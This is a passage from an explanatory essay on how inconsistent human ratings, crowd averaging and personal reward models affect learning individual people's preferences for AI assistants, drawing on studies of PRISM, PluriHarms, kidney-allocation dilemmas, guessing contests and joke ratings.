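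Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of people's ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By that standard, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Some of these differences were justified, however, because the prompts were similar but not identical. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. The other three pairs are a fairer test because both prompts had the same meaning. In those three, 71% of the ratings differed by no more than 15 points, while 17% differed by more than 30. One person rated the harm of a request for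 help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a reworded request for much the same thing at 0.

### Answers without a settled preference

Inconsistent answers may mean the person had no preference to report. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*, a concept that goes back to Converse's work on voters. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A *constructed preference* does reflect real considerations, but the person puts them together only when asked. Somebody who has never thought about blunt feedback may remember a helpful teacher on Monday and a cruel one on Thursday, and give a different answer each day.

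Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. They sorted the cases into four types to see which kinds of inconsistency occur in AI training data.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine greeting | 25 |
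| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or another failure of the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply condemning anyone who leads an insurrection | 1 |

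These counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary training data, because the researchers chose cases that were inconsistent. A genuine, settled preference would rarely produce the 15-point difference needed to enter the sample. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content. They treated a greeting as giving no plausible basis for a preference, so a changed rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition.

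The distinction still affects what a developer should do. Asking ten more times about a greeting would be no use, because the person has no preference to measure. Repeating the role-model question might show how often the person values neutrality over a clear stance, which is useful if the assistant faces that choice often. If the person misread a reply, the developer should make the task clearer.

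In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, scoring prompts 13 points lower for harm, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent ratings were random errors around the same average, removing them would not have shifted the results in one direction, so a developer who averages over a population can't assume that such ratings cancel out.

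But the verdicts left after filtering may not be the right ones. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily give answers 15 points apart. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the scale itself. In that case, filtering would remove people with moderate views and align the AI to the population's stricter members instead of the whole population. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

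Wu tested whether people notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant defended the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

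Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. Wu takes it as evidence that people construct preferences during the task, but it doesn't prove that they had none when they chose. The participants couldn't see both replies when they wrote their explanations, and they may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave explanations that matched their original choice. The experiment shows that asking people to explain an answer is a poor way to check it, but it doesn't measure how often they would make the same choice again.

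### Whether instability is confined to close calls

Inconsistency may do little harm if people waver only between options they value almost equally. A writer who slightly prefers a blunt reply on Monday and a gentle one on Tuesday loses little whichever one the assistant gives.

The kidney studies partly support this reply. People were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs. On the contested pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants were more consistent when their estimated priorities for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers estimated those priorities partly from the repeated answers, which could create some of the correlation. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating priorities from the other pairs, and they also found more instability in close cases. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because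 participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the most evenly divided pair, those answers took 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for the usual choice.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 75 judgments after three days. When they had first called one reply much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. The difference fits the close-call explanation, though with so few judgments it could be due to chance. Close calls can't explain the roughly one quarter of strong preferences that participants did not repeat, unless people also misjudge how strongly they feel.

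Moral dilemmas provide clearer evidence against the close-call explanation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six scenarios in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same scenarios about a week later with the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Participants changed their rating 49% of the time, and 14% of the time they moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

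The average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale, although a move of two points, from 3 to 5 or back, was enough to switch sides. Many people who reversed their judgment had evidently given a fairly definite answer at least once. But 46% of participants never reversed any of their six judgments, and most of the others reversed only one or two.

A close call can still matter to the people it affects, as when a participant is indifferent between two kidney patients. Close cases are also where a developer can learn the most about how a person makes trade-offs, since anyone can predict that a participant will favor a patient who is better on every count. To learn how many years of waiting offset ten years of life, a developer needs answers about patients for whom the two nearly balance, and those are the answers people are most likely to change.

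Errors in close cases can also damage training. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing 30% of the recorded choices. In one smaller model, reversing the clearest choices changed which reply the model scored higher in 23% of pairs, while reversing the closest ones changed it in 40%. This is harsher than ordinary inconsistency because Wu reversed every choice among the closest 30%, so those data consistently favored the wrong reply. Someone who can't decide between two replies picks each about half the time, which correctly trains the model to score them about equally.

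The close-call argument therefore still has some force for matters that affect only the user. If a writer wavers between two similar responses, the assistant can choose either. The argument is weaker when the choice affects other people, or when the user's definite answers also change.

### Noise or a change of mind

A changed answer may also be an improvement. If someone thinks over a moral dilemma for a week and reaches a new view, an assistant should give the later answer more weight rather than average the two. Averaging is appropriate when the answers differ because of noise. Two answers aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but a third can help, since a considered change should usually last.

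Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round, and 241 remained in the analysis. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of a reversal between the second and third as people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence that most changes did not come from careful thought. The result suggests that some people waver repeatedly, but it doesn't show what share of the changes lasted. If everyone had a fixed tendency and answered independently each time, half of all switches between two options would be reversed in the next round, because the one answer of the three that differs from the others is as likely to be the first as the second.

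Their other evidence also suggests that most reversals didn't come from reflection. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the scenarios had changed their mind about any of them, and these participants accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change. But people may not know why they changed, and one of the tests was unreliable. The correlation between successive rounds also rose from 0.66 to 0.74, so some participants may have been settling into a view.

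The kidney data also contain signs of lasting change. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but independent noise can't explain it. For the least stable participants, predictions from a model trained on one session usually got worse as more questions went by. Their preferences may have drifted, or they may have grown tired and answered more carelessly.

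The participants who simplified their decisions raise a similar problem. Someone who begins by weighing eight details about each patient and ends by looking mainly at life expectancy may have worked out what matters to them, or may have become bored. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. The choices look the same either way, so the developer would have to ask the participant for reasons.

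Over longer periods, a person's answers can also change because the world does. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026) describes choices between COVID-19 vaccines in three waves of surveys across nine countries. Preferences were highly consistent overall, but the importance of particular features shifted between waves, in ways that differed by country. Someone who cared more about one feature of a vaccine in a later wave may have had a good reason. An old answer that an assistant relies on can therefore be out of date, even if the person gave it carefully and would have repeated it the next day.

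## When the average of many people beats one person's answer

The personal component of someone's answers is the part that differs from the general view and would still differ if they answered again next month. Averaging over many people removes it. This improves an estimate of a fact, such as an ox's weight, because the personal component is an error there, and someone who guesses 100 pounds less than most people is probably wrong. But someone who finds a joke less funny than most people do isn't wrong about anything, and averaging loses that difference, which is part of what an AI serving that person should learn.

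### Guessing weights and numbers

The best-known example of an accurate crowd comes from a livestock show in the west of England in 1906. Visitors competed for a prize by guessing what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The scientist Francis Galton collected the 800 tickets. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, as van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) recount in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*.

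Van Dolder and van den Assem's own data show that crowds can also miss badly. In 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain asked visitors to guess the number of small objects in a large champagne glass and offered €100,000 for the closest guess. Some guesses were so high that the ordinary average was at least 346% too high every year. The researchers therefore preferred the geometric mean, which huge guesses affect less. It was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. The casinos received more than 400,000 guesses in 2015, so chance can't explain that year's result; people's errors didn't cancel out because they tended to be in the same direction.

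The *diversity prediction theorem* gives the exact relationship between a crowd's error and its members' errors:

crowd's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their guesses

Suppose three people guess the weight of a 1,200-pound ox at 1,110, 1,170 and 1,230 pounds. They miss by 90, 30 and 30 pounds, so their average squared error is 3,300. The variance of their guesses is 2,400. By the theorem, the crowd's squared error is 3,300 − 2,400 = 900, a miss of 30 pounds, which matches their average guess of 1,170.

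The theorem holds for any set of guesses, however little the people making them know. Because a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors. The crowd's advantage over its average member grows as the guesses become more varied. This result is Scott Page's, and *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* builds on it. But the best member may beat the crowd, and variety alone doesn't make a crowd accurate. A fourth person who guessed 3,000 pounds would add a lot of variety and make the crowd's answer wrong by more than 400 pounds.

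For a choice between two options, the corresponding result is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, to which Page and Shapiro appealed. It assumes that one option is correct, and that people err independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of choosing it. The majority's chance of being right then approaches 100% as the group grows. If three people are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two of them are right is

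0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the assumptions about independence and competence conflict. People who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, so their errors can be independent only if we consider one body of evidence at a time. But when that evidence is misleading, each person may be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and 30% of the time on the fifth, where the evidence misleads them. One person is right 62% of the time overall. A huge group is almost always right on the first four and almost always wrong on the fifth, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. Larger groups are more reliable in this example, but even huge ones are fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats the reliability of larger groups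 and the infallibility of huge ones as separate claims, and describes both as controversial.

In practice, crowds tend to help with factual questions. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. The crowd did better than its average member overall, though results varied a lot.

### Asking the same person again

One person can also answer the same question several times, and the average of those answers is called an *inner crowd*. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, immediately for 255 people and three weeks later for the other 173. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment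 with 471 students who answered again immediately and 140 who did so after three weeks.

| Mean squared error | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Reduction from first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Original, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Replication, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Replication, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

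In all four groups, the average was more accurate than either guess alone, but the improvement was small. In the original experiment, averaging two immediate guesses reduced the typical miss from about 23.6 percentage points to 22.5. Second guesses were worse than first ones, so participants hadn't looked up the answers in between.

The evidence on whether it helps to wait between guesses is mixed. A three-week delay greatly increased the average's advantage over the first guess in the original experiment but hardly changed it in the replication. The delay clearly increased the average's advantage over the second guess in the replication but not in the original.

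Vul and Pashler expressed the value of asking again as λ, the fraction of another person's guess that one more guess from the same person is worth. If λ is 1, asking the same person again is as good as asking somebody new, and if λ is 0, it is useless. Averaging N guesses from one person then reduces the error to

1/[1 + λ(N − 1)]

of its original size, leaving aside any error that everybody shares. Vul and Pashler estimated λ at about one-tenth for an immediate second guess and about one-third after three weeks. Two guesses from one person were therefore worth 1.1 people in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

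The formula implies that each extra guess is worth as much as the one before. With λ at one-third, 31 guesses from one person would be as good as one guess each from 11 people. Vul and Pashler couldn't test this because they collected only two guesses per person. In the casino contests, visitors could enter more than once, and thousands made at least ten guesses. Van Dolder and van den Assem found that ten guesses from one person were worth only as much as one guess each from 1.6 to 2 people. They estimated that even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.6 to 2.1 people's guesses.

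The gains stop because people have stable biases. Someone who misjudges the depth of the glass will misjudge it every time, and averaging that person's guesses removes only occasion noise. If people don't learn between guesses, the most that one person's guesses can be worth is

1 + (variance of occasion noise / variance of stable biases)

In the contests, stable biases varied about twice as much as occasion noise, so the limit is about 1.5 people. Averaging each person's guesses in random order, to remove the effect of learning, gave limits between 1.46 and 1.57.

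Waiting seemed to help more in the casinos than in the replication. Averaging two guesses made at the same time reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, compared with about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. But visitors chose when to come back, so those who returned weeks later may have differed from those who entered several guesses at once. The researchers estimated that even with extremely long gaps between guesses, averaging one person's guesses would be no more accurate than averaging two people's.

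### The same numbers for a matter of taste

A person's stable difference from other people limits the inner crowd on questions of fact, but on matters of taste it is what the developer wants to measure. In Leder and colleagues' study of abstract art, this personal component was also about twice as large as occasion noise. The table uses that two-to-one split to compare a question of fact, where everyone's errors are centered on the truth, with a question of taste, where the target is one person's stable view. Errors are shown relative to that of a single factual guess, which is set at 100%.

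| Source of the estimate | Error on a question of fact | Error on a question of taste |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the person | 100% | 33% |
| Many answers from the person | 67% | 0% |
| Average of many people | 0% | 67% |

The ranking of the last two rows reverses. Someone with no access to other people could do little to improve a guess about the champagne glass, but could eventually give a nearly perfect account of their own taste in art. Van Dolder and van den Assem similarly suggest using inner crowds in strictly personal matters, because nobody else may know enough to answer.

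But this comparison assumes the person has already seen the painting. An assistant often has to predict whether a user will like something new. That question has a correct answer, which varies by user, and the user's own forecast may be poor.

### Predicting what someone will enjoy

Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018) tested whether other people's judgments help predict what a person will enjoy in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*. IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, an article from Müller-Trede's business school, describes the two experiments. In one, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, people watched clips from short films and forecast how much they would enjoy the full films, then watched the films a week later and rated their actual enjoyment. In both, a simple average of other people's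 judgments helped predict what a given person would enjoy.

In the researchers' model, how much a person gains from a crowd's opinion depends on three things. *Taste discrimination* is how clearly the person distinguishes what they like from what they don't, relative to the noise in their judgments. A listener who knows nothing about jazz may rate jazz pieces almost at random, so nearly anyone's opinion helps. A jazz enthusiast gains less and needs advice from people with similar taste. *Similarity* is how closely the crowd's preferences match the person's own. *Crowd diversity* is how much the crowd's members differ from one another, which helps because their quirks can cancel out. Similarity and diversity partly conflict, since people who all share the person's taste also resemble one another. Crowds that balanced the two well needed only about 10 to 15 members.

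People seem to choose advice much as the model recommends. In four experiments on musical choices, *Receiving advice on matters of taste* found that people with sharper taste discrimination were more likely than others to seek out an adviser who resembled them instead of following the majority.

The film experiment's result applies best to decisions whose outcomes the user can't yet judge. A writer can read a blunt reply and a gentle one in a minute and say which is better, so other people's opinions add little. But a writer choosing between two year-long courses has tried neither, and reports from 15 people who took them may be more useful than the writer's own prediction.

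In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) examined when to follow a whole crowd and when to follow only similar people. They used ratings from 14,000 people who had each scored the same 100 jokes from −10 to +10. They divided these people into simulated communities of 250 and pretended that each person had rated only some of the jokes. They then tested how well each strategy predicted which of two other jokes the person had rated higher.

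Tastes in jokes varied widely. Two people's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.11, and copying a randomly chosen person gave the right answer for about 54% of pairs of jokes. Averaging helped because it removed other people's quirks. The average rating of each joke had a correlation of 0.33 with a typical individual's ratings, three times the correlation between two individuals.

The best method depended on how many jokes the person had already rated. With five ratings, averaging the whole community, or everyone whose taste seemed at all similar, worked best for more than four-fifths of people. After about 15 ratings, following the ten most similar people, or giving more weight to people with more similar taste, was better on average than averaging the whole community. The weighted method needed about 20 ratings to beat the average of everyone who seemed at all similar, and following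 the ten most similar people needed about 35. With 75 ratings, the two broad averages were best for only 10% of people. Following the single most similar person almost never worked best. With so few shared ratings, the person who looks most similar has often agreed only by luck.

This is a trade-off between two kinds of error. The whole crowd's average doesn't depend on the user's ratings, so it is steady, but it is wrong wherever the user's taste is unusual. A selected group can match the user's taste, but a developer with little data will select the wrong people. The same trade-off applies to reward models that use data from similar users. Analytis and colleagues had only one rating of each joke from each person, so they compared ways of using other people's answers but couldn't test the crowd against a person's own earlier rating of the same joke.

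### Guessing what other people like

One person can also imitate a crowd by guessing what the average person would say. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, asked 543 Japanese adults how much they would like to hang each of five paintings on their wall, and how much the average person would. They also asked 56 students similar questions about 24 songs. They tested whether averaging a participant's two answers predicted other participants' tastes better than the participant's own liking alone.

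Based on the published components of the error, blending reduced the squared error by about 10% for paintings and 23% for songs. A blended answer predicted other people's ratings as well as the average opinion of 1.36 people for paintings and 1.92 people for songs. For songs, blending was therefore nearly as good as averaging in a second person's opinion.

Much of this gain comes from making predictions less extreme. Fujisaki and colleagues used a formula from Müller-Trede and colleagues that divides the squared error of one person's ratings, as predictions of another's, into three parts:

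(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − r × s₂)² + (1 − r²) × s₂²

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the adviser's ratings, m₂ and s₂ are those of the person receiving the advice, and r is the correlation between their ratings. Suppose both people average 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and r is 0.3. The squared error is 0 + 306 + 569 = 875. If the adviser moves every rating halfway toward 50, the middle term falls from 306 to 25 and the total falls to 594.

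But the adviser still ranks the songs in the same order. Blending clearly improved only this middle part in both of Fujisaki and colleagues' experiments. So blending may help an assistant predict how much people will like a song without helping it choose between two songs.

People are also poor judges of what others like. *Do we know others' visual liking?* (Niimi and Watanabe, 2014) found, in three experiments with objects such as cars and chairs, that people's guesses about the average rating were biased toward their own ratings and predicted the average no better than their own liking did. Fujisaki and colleagues found that people with unusual tastes were worse at guessing the average, but that blending improved their predictions the most because their own tastes were such a poor guide to other people's.

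All these comparisons concern predicting other people's tastes, so they are relevant to an assistant that serves a population. If the assistant serves the participant who gave the answers, blending in a guess about the average would make it reflect that participant's taste less accurately.

### Polarized, unusual and imitative crowds

An average is a poor guide to individuals when tastes are polarized. Suppose half of an assistant's users would rate a blunt reply 6 out of 7 and the other half would rate it 2. The average is 4, which is two points off for every user, and asking more people won't reduce that error. If a user's own answer is typically off by one point, it has half the error of the average. An assistant that is moderately blunt with everyone may satisfy neither group.

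The crowd's average can be even less accurate for people with unusual tastes. In the joke study, it predicted more than 70% of choices for people with the most conventional tastes, but did worse than a coin toss for people whose ratings tended to be the opposite of everyone else's. These people had the most to gain from finding a few similar users, which was often worthwhile even when they had rated few jokes. A developer who reports only average accuracy across users would miss how poorly the crowd's average predicts their choices.

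Averaging also helps less when people copy one another. If the three people guessing the ox's weight hear that their average is 1,170 pounds and each moves halfway toward it, their guesses become 1,140, 1,170 and 1,200. Two of them are now closer to the true weight, and their average squared error falls from 3,300 to 1,500, but the average of their guesses is still 30 pounds off.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues let 144 people revise their answers to factual questions after seeing other people's answers. The answers moved closer together, but the crowd did not become more accurate. A narrow range of answers can therefore look like strong agreement when it is partly imitation.

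Copying can also make the crowd less accurate. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who saw more of other people's forecasts gave less weight to their own private information. Their individual forecasts improved, but the consensus got worse because it lost that information. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, by Frey and van de Rijt, compared groups whose members answered independently with groups whose members could see earlier answers. The independent groups produced more correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, they got 24 of 25 questions right, while the other groups got 17.

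When people imitate each other's tastes, what is popular can differ from what they privately like. *A normative theory of luck* describes how early popularity can reinforce itself by attracting more followers. If raters can see that a reply already has many votes, the average may reflect those votes more than the reply's quality.

### Moral views as facts or commitments

A user may believe that eating meat is wrong, or that a kidney should go to whoever has waited longest. It isn't obvious whether such views can be correct, like a guess about an ox's weight, or are more like reactions to a joke. The theorems can't settle this because, as Spiekermann explains in *Jury theorems*, they assume that one option is objectively correct. They concern finding the truth rather than representing people's views or preferences fairly.

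There are good reasons to think moral views are attempts to find a common truth. People give reasons for them, change their minds after hearing arguments and think their opponents are mistaken, which they rarely do when they disagree about whether a joke is funny. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* uses versions of the jury theorem to defend a similar view of politics, in which voters are sometimes trying to identify the policy that best promotes the public good.

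If a question has a right answer, a person's lasting departure from it is an error, even if that person always answers the same way. In the most evenly divided of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney cases, about 60% of the variation in answers came from lasting differences between people. If there is a right answer about who should get the kidney, asking one participant ten times would not remove that participant's lasting error, but asking many people might. Yet participants chose the more popular patient only 53% of the time, and 52 people choosing at random could easily produce a split that close.

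The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet for moral questions. People learn morality from their families, religions and laws, so a million people from one tradition may share a mistake. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and if they were wrong, adding more voters would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

*The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* argues that the conditions fail whichever account of morality is correct. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, it is doubtful that voters are right about them more often than not. If the right option is whatever most people favor, voters can't all be both competent and sincere, because anyone who disagrees with the majority must either vote sincerely and be wrong or vote for what they expect most others to favor. These objections make the size of a majority weak evidence that it is right, though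 they don't show that crowds are useless on moral questions.

Other value judgments look more like personal commitments. Suppose a user hasn't eaten meat for 20 years and asks an assistant to plan a dinner. Most people would enjoy a beef stew, but that gives the assistant no reason to suggest one, and halving the beef wouldn't make the dinner acceptable to the user. The assistant most needs to know how this user differs from the crowd. Asking the user again could still help by showing whether an occasional request for chicken was a lapse or a change of mind.

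This reading works best for choices about a person's own life and less well for judgments that make demands on other people. Someone who opposes torture usually means more than that they would rather not take part in it, and a user who thinks torture is acceptable can't make it so by holding that view consistently. Even if both views are commitments, an assistant that acts on one of them will affect people who never agreed to it.

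Many moral views also contain beliefs about facts, and the two are hard to separate. Calling a farm cruel both describes how it treats animals and condemns it. Still, the assistant can check what a view depends on. If the user avoids beef only because they overestimate how much pollution cattle farming causes, better information could change their mind, and a well-informed crowd might supply it. Other people's average opinion is irrelevant if the user's reason is that they don't want an animal killed for their food.

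## How well reward models learn one person's preferences

An assistant serving someone whose tastes differ from the crowd's has to learn how they differ, often from a few dozen choices that the person might not make again. One way to do this is with a personal reward model. Researchers have built many of these, and some work very well on simulated users. But most have done little better than a pooled reward model on real people's choices, and several have done worse.

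### Three ways to build a personal reward model

A developer can train a separate reward model for each person by copying an existing one and fine-tuning the copy on that person's choices. With enough choices, the copy can learn almost any preference, however unusual. But each person has to supply all the choices for their own model, even when thousands of others have similar tastes.

A developer can instead train one shared model and give it information about the person it is scoring replies for. This might be a user number placed before the request, a list of numbers learned for each user, the user's past choices or a written description of their tastes. The model can then learn patterns across people. If writers who dislike long introductions also tend to prefer blunt comments, the model can use a writer's answer about introductions to help predict their preference on bluntness too. A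 user number doesn't help with someone who wasn't in the training data, but the model can use a new person's past choices or description straight away.

A *low-dimensional* model limits the ways in which people can differ. It describes every reply by a short list of features that are the same for all users, and describes each user by a list of weights on those features:

score for one user = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_K × feature K

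Suppose the two features are bluntness and detail. The blunt reply has 0.9 for bluntness and 0.2 for detail, while the gentle reply has 0.1 and 0.7. A user with weights of 2 and 1 gives the blunt reply a score of 2.0 and the gentle one 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will pick the blunt reply 75% of the time. For a user with weights of −1 and 1, the scores are −0.7 and 0.6, and the predicted rate is 21%. In practice, the features are patterns in the numbers that a language model uses to represent text, and they rarely have such simple names.

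This method needs few answers per person because it learns only a few weights for each one. In the version described in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), the language model represents each reply as 4,096 numbers. Learning a personal weight for every number would mean estimating 4,096 weights from one user's choices. Instead, the developer learns eight shared features from everyone's choices and estimates only eight weights for each user. But if a user cares about something the features leave out, the model can't learn it from that user's answers, however many they give.

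### Why the other users have to differ

Learning one person's preferences in this way depends on having a varied population to learn the features from. Suppose everyone in the data who likes blunt replies likes detailed ones just as much. The model can learn from their choices how much they value the two together, but not how much they value each one. This doesn't harm these users, but the model will serve a new user badly if they want blunt replies without detail.

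*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a precise version of this requirement for a fixed group of users. Kang measures *regret*, which is how much worse the recommended reply is than the user's best reply, according to that user's own scores. The simple learner refits the features and weights after each choice and favors the replies it currently scores highest, without deliberately experimenting.

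Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, this learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Together, the users' weights must cover every direction in the features that could change which reply is best for someone. If they don't, every learner in a broad class can face total regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. A million people with identical weights reveal only one direction, so diversity matters more than the number of users.

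The theorem assumes that a low-dimensional model is correct and that each user's best reply beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The second assumption excludes close calls, where people waver most. Kang tested the prediction only in simulations, in which ten artificial users chose according to the assumed formula. Regret built up early in training and then almost stopped growing. These simulations don't show whether real users' choices meet the theorem's assumptions.

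### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including a pooled model, separate models and several kinds of shared model. Two of their three datasets are synthetic.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Agreement between each user and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated people with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style | 6 | 100% | 51–59% |
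| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models, each playing a user | 8 | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Human annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 5 | 49% | 81–87% |

Separate models were a strong baseline and came second overall. The best method was a shared model that learned a list of numbers for each user and trained partly on that user's preferences and partly on a generic user's. It improved on separate models by up to 6%. When users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. The weakest method retrieved three of the user's past choices and put them in a language model's prompt. Its accuracy was close to chance, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of the seven-billion-parameter model they used.

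Shared models can do worse for unusual users than they do on average. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences. A separate model for this user captured them well, while the shared model that did best on average captured them only partly. Sharing data helps most when other people's preferences are a useful guide to the user's own, so the people who most need a personal model may gain the least from sharing data.

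Dong and colleagues also tested the methods with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new user in Personal-LLM. With this little data, a method trained to learn new people's preferences from a few examples performed nearly as well as separate models trained on about 100,000 comparisons. Using the model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than the pooled model.

These results are probably too optimistic about real people because simulated users never contradict themselves. If a person departs from their usual choice one time in five, each answer carries at most about 28% as much information as a perfectly reliable one, so 300 of their answers are worth at most about 83 from a simulated user. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, all the methods performed about equally well except the one that retrieved past choices. Personal models added little because the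 annotators mostly agreed.

### The cost to safety and reasoning

Training a model to match one person can also damage what it learned earlier. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on tests of safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it for individual users. They tested it on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons in which one reply is clearly better, for instance because it refuses a dangerous request or contains correct reasoning. On the two synthetic datasets, the model got better at predicting the user's choices, but its performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. They call this loss the "personalization tax".

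The simulated users hadn't asked for unsafe replies or bad reasoning, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of preferences can change how a model scores unrelated replies. On the human annotators' choices, the scores for safety and reasoning stayed largely stable, but so did prediction accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with real users who differ a lot.

Low-dimensional models might lose less because they adjust only a few numbers for each user. But if those numbers can be negative, a model can predict the opposite of what a user prefers. When Eldagla and colleagues used a single feature, 13 of 1,000 fits gave the user a negative overall weight, which reversed all of that user's predicted preferences. If a general feature such as accuracy or harmlessness got a negative weight by mistake, the assistant would favor replies that almost nobody wants. Gârbacea's bounded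 personalization, which keeps safety and accuracy the same for everyone, would reduce both risks.

### Working out the room for personalization

If a pooled model predicts someone's choices 70% of the time and that person agrees with their own earlier choices 80% of the time, the room for personalization is ten points. A personal model that reached 75% would close half of that gap.

A personal model could gain at most ten points if the person were inconsistent on some questions and fully consistent on the rest. Suppose they always give the same answer to 60% of questions and toss a coin for the other 40%. They will repeat their answers 80% of the time, because half the coin tosses will match, and even a perfect model will be right only 80% of the time.

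The limit on a model's accuracy is higher if the person wavers slightly on every question. Someone who gives their usual answer 88.7% of the time also has a self-agreement of 80% (0.887² + 0.113²). A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88.7% of the time, almost 19 points better than the pooled model. The limit for a person with 80% self-agreement lies between 80% and 88.7%, so subtracting the pooled model's accuracy from 80% can understate what a model might gain by learning from many of that person's answers.

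Most datasets of choices between AI replies don't allow this calculation, because nobody asked the users the same question twice. Dong and colleagues had to leave the annotators' consistency on TL;DR blank, and guessed that people's consistency is probably no higher than 90%. Since the majority already matched each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time, no method had much room to improve on that. When a personal model does no better than a pooled one, there may have been nothing to gain, or the model may have failed to learn a real difference.

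### Results on real users

Eldagla and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They split each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a part for that user alone. Setting every personal part to zero turns the personal model into a pooled one, so the change in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contribute.

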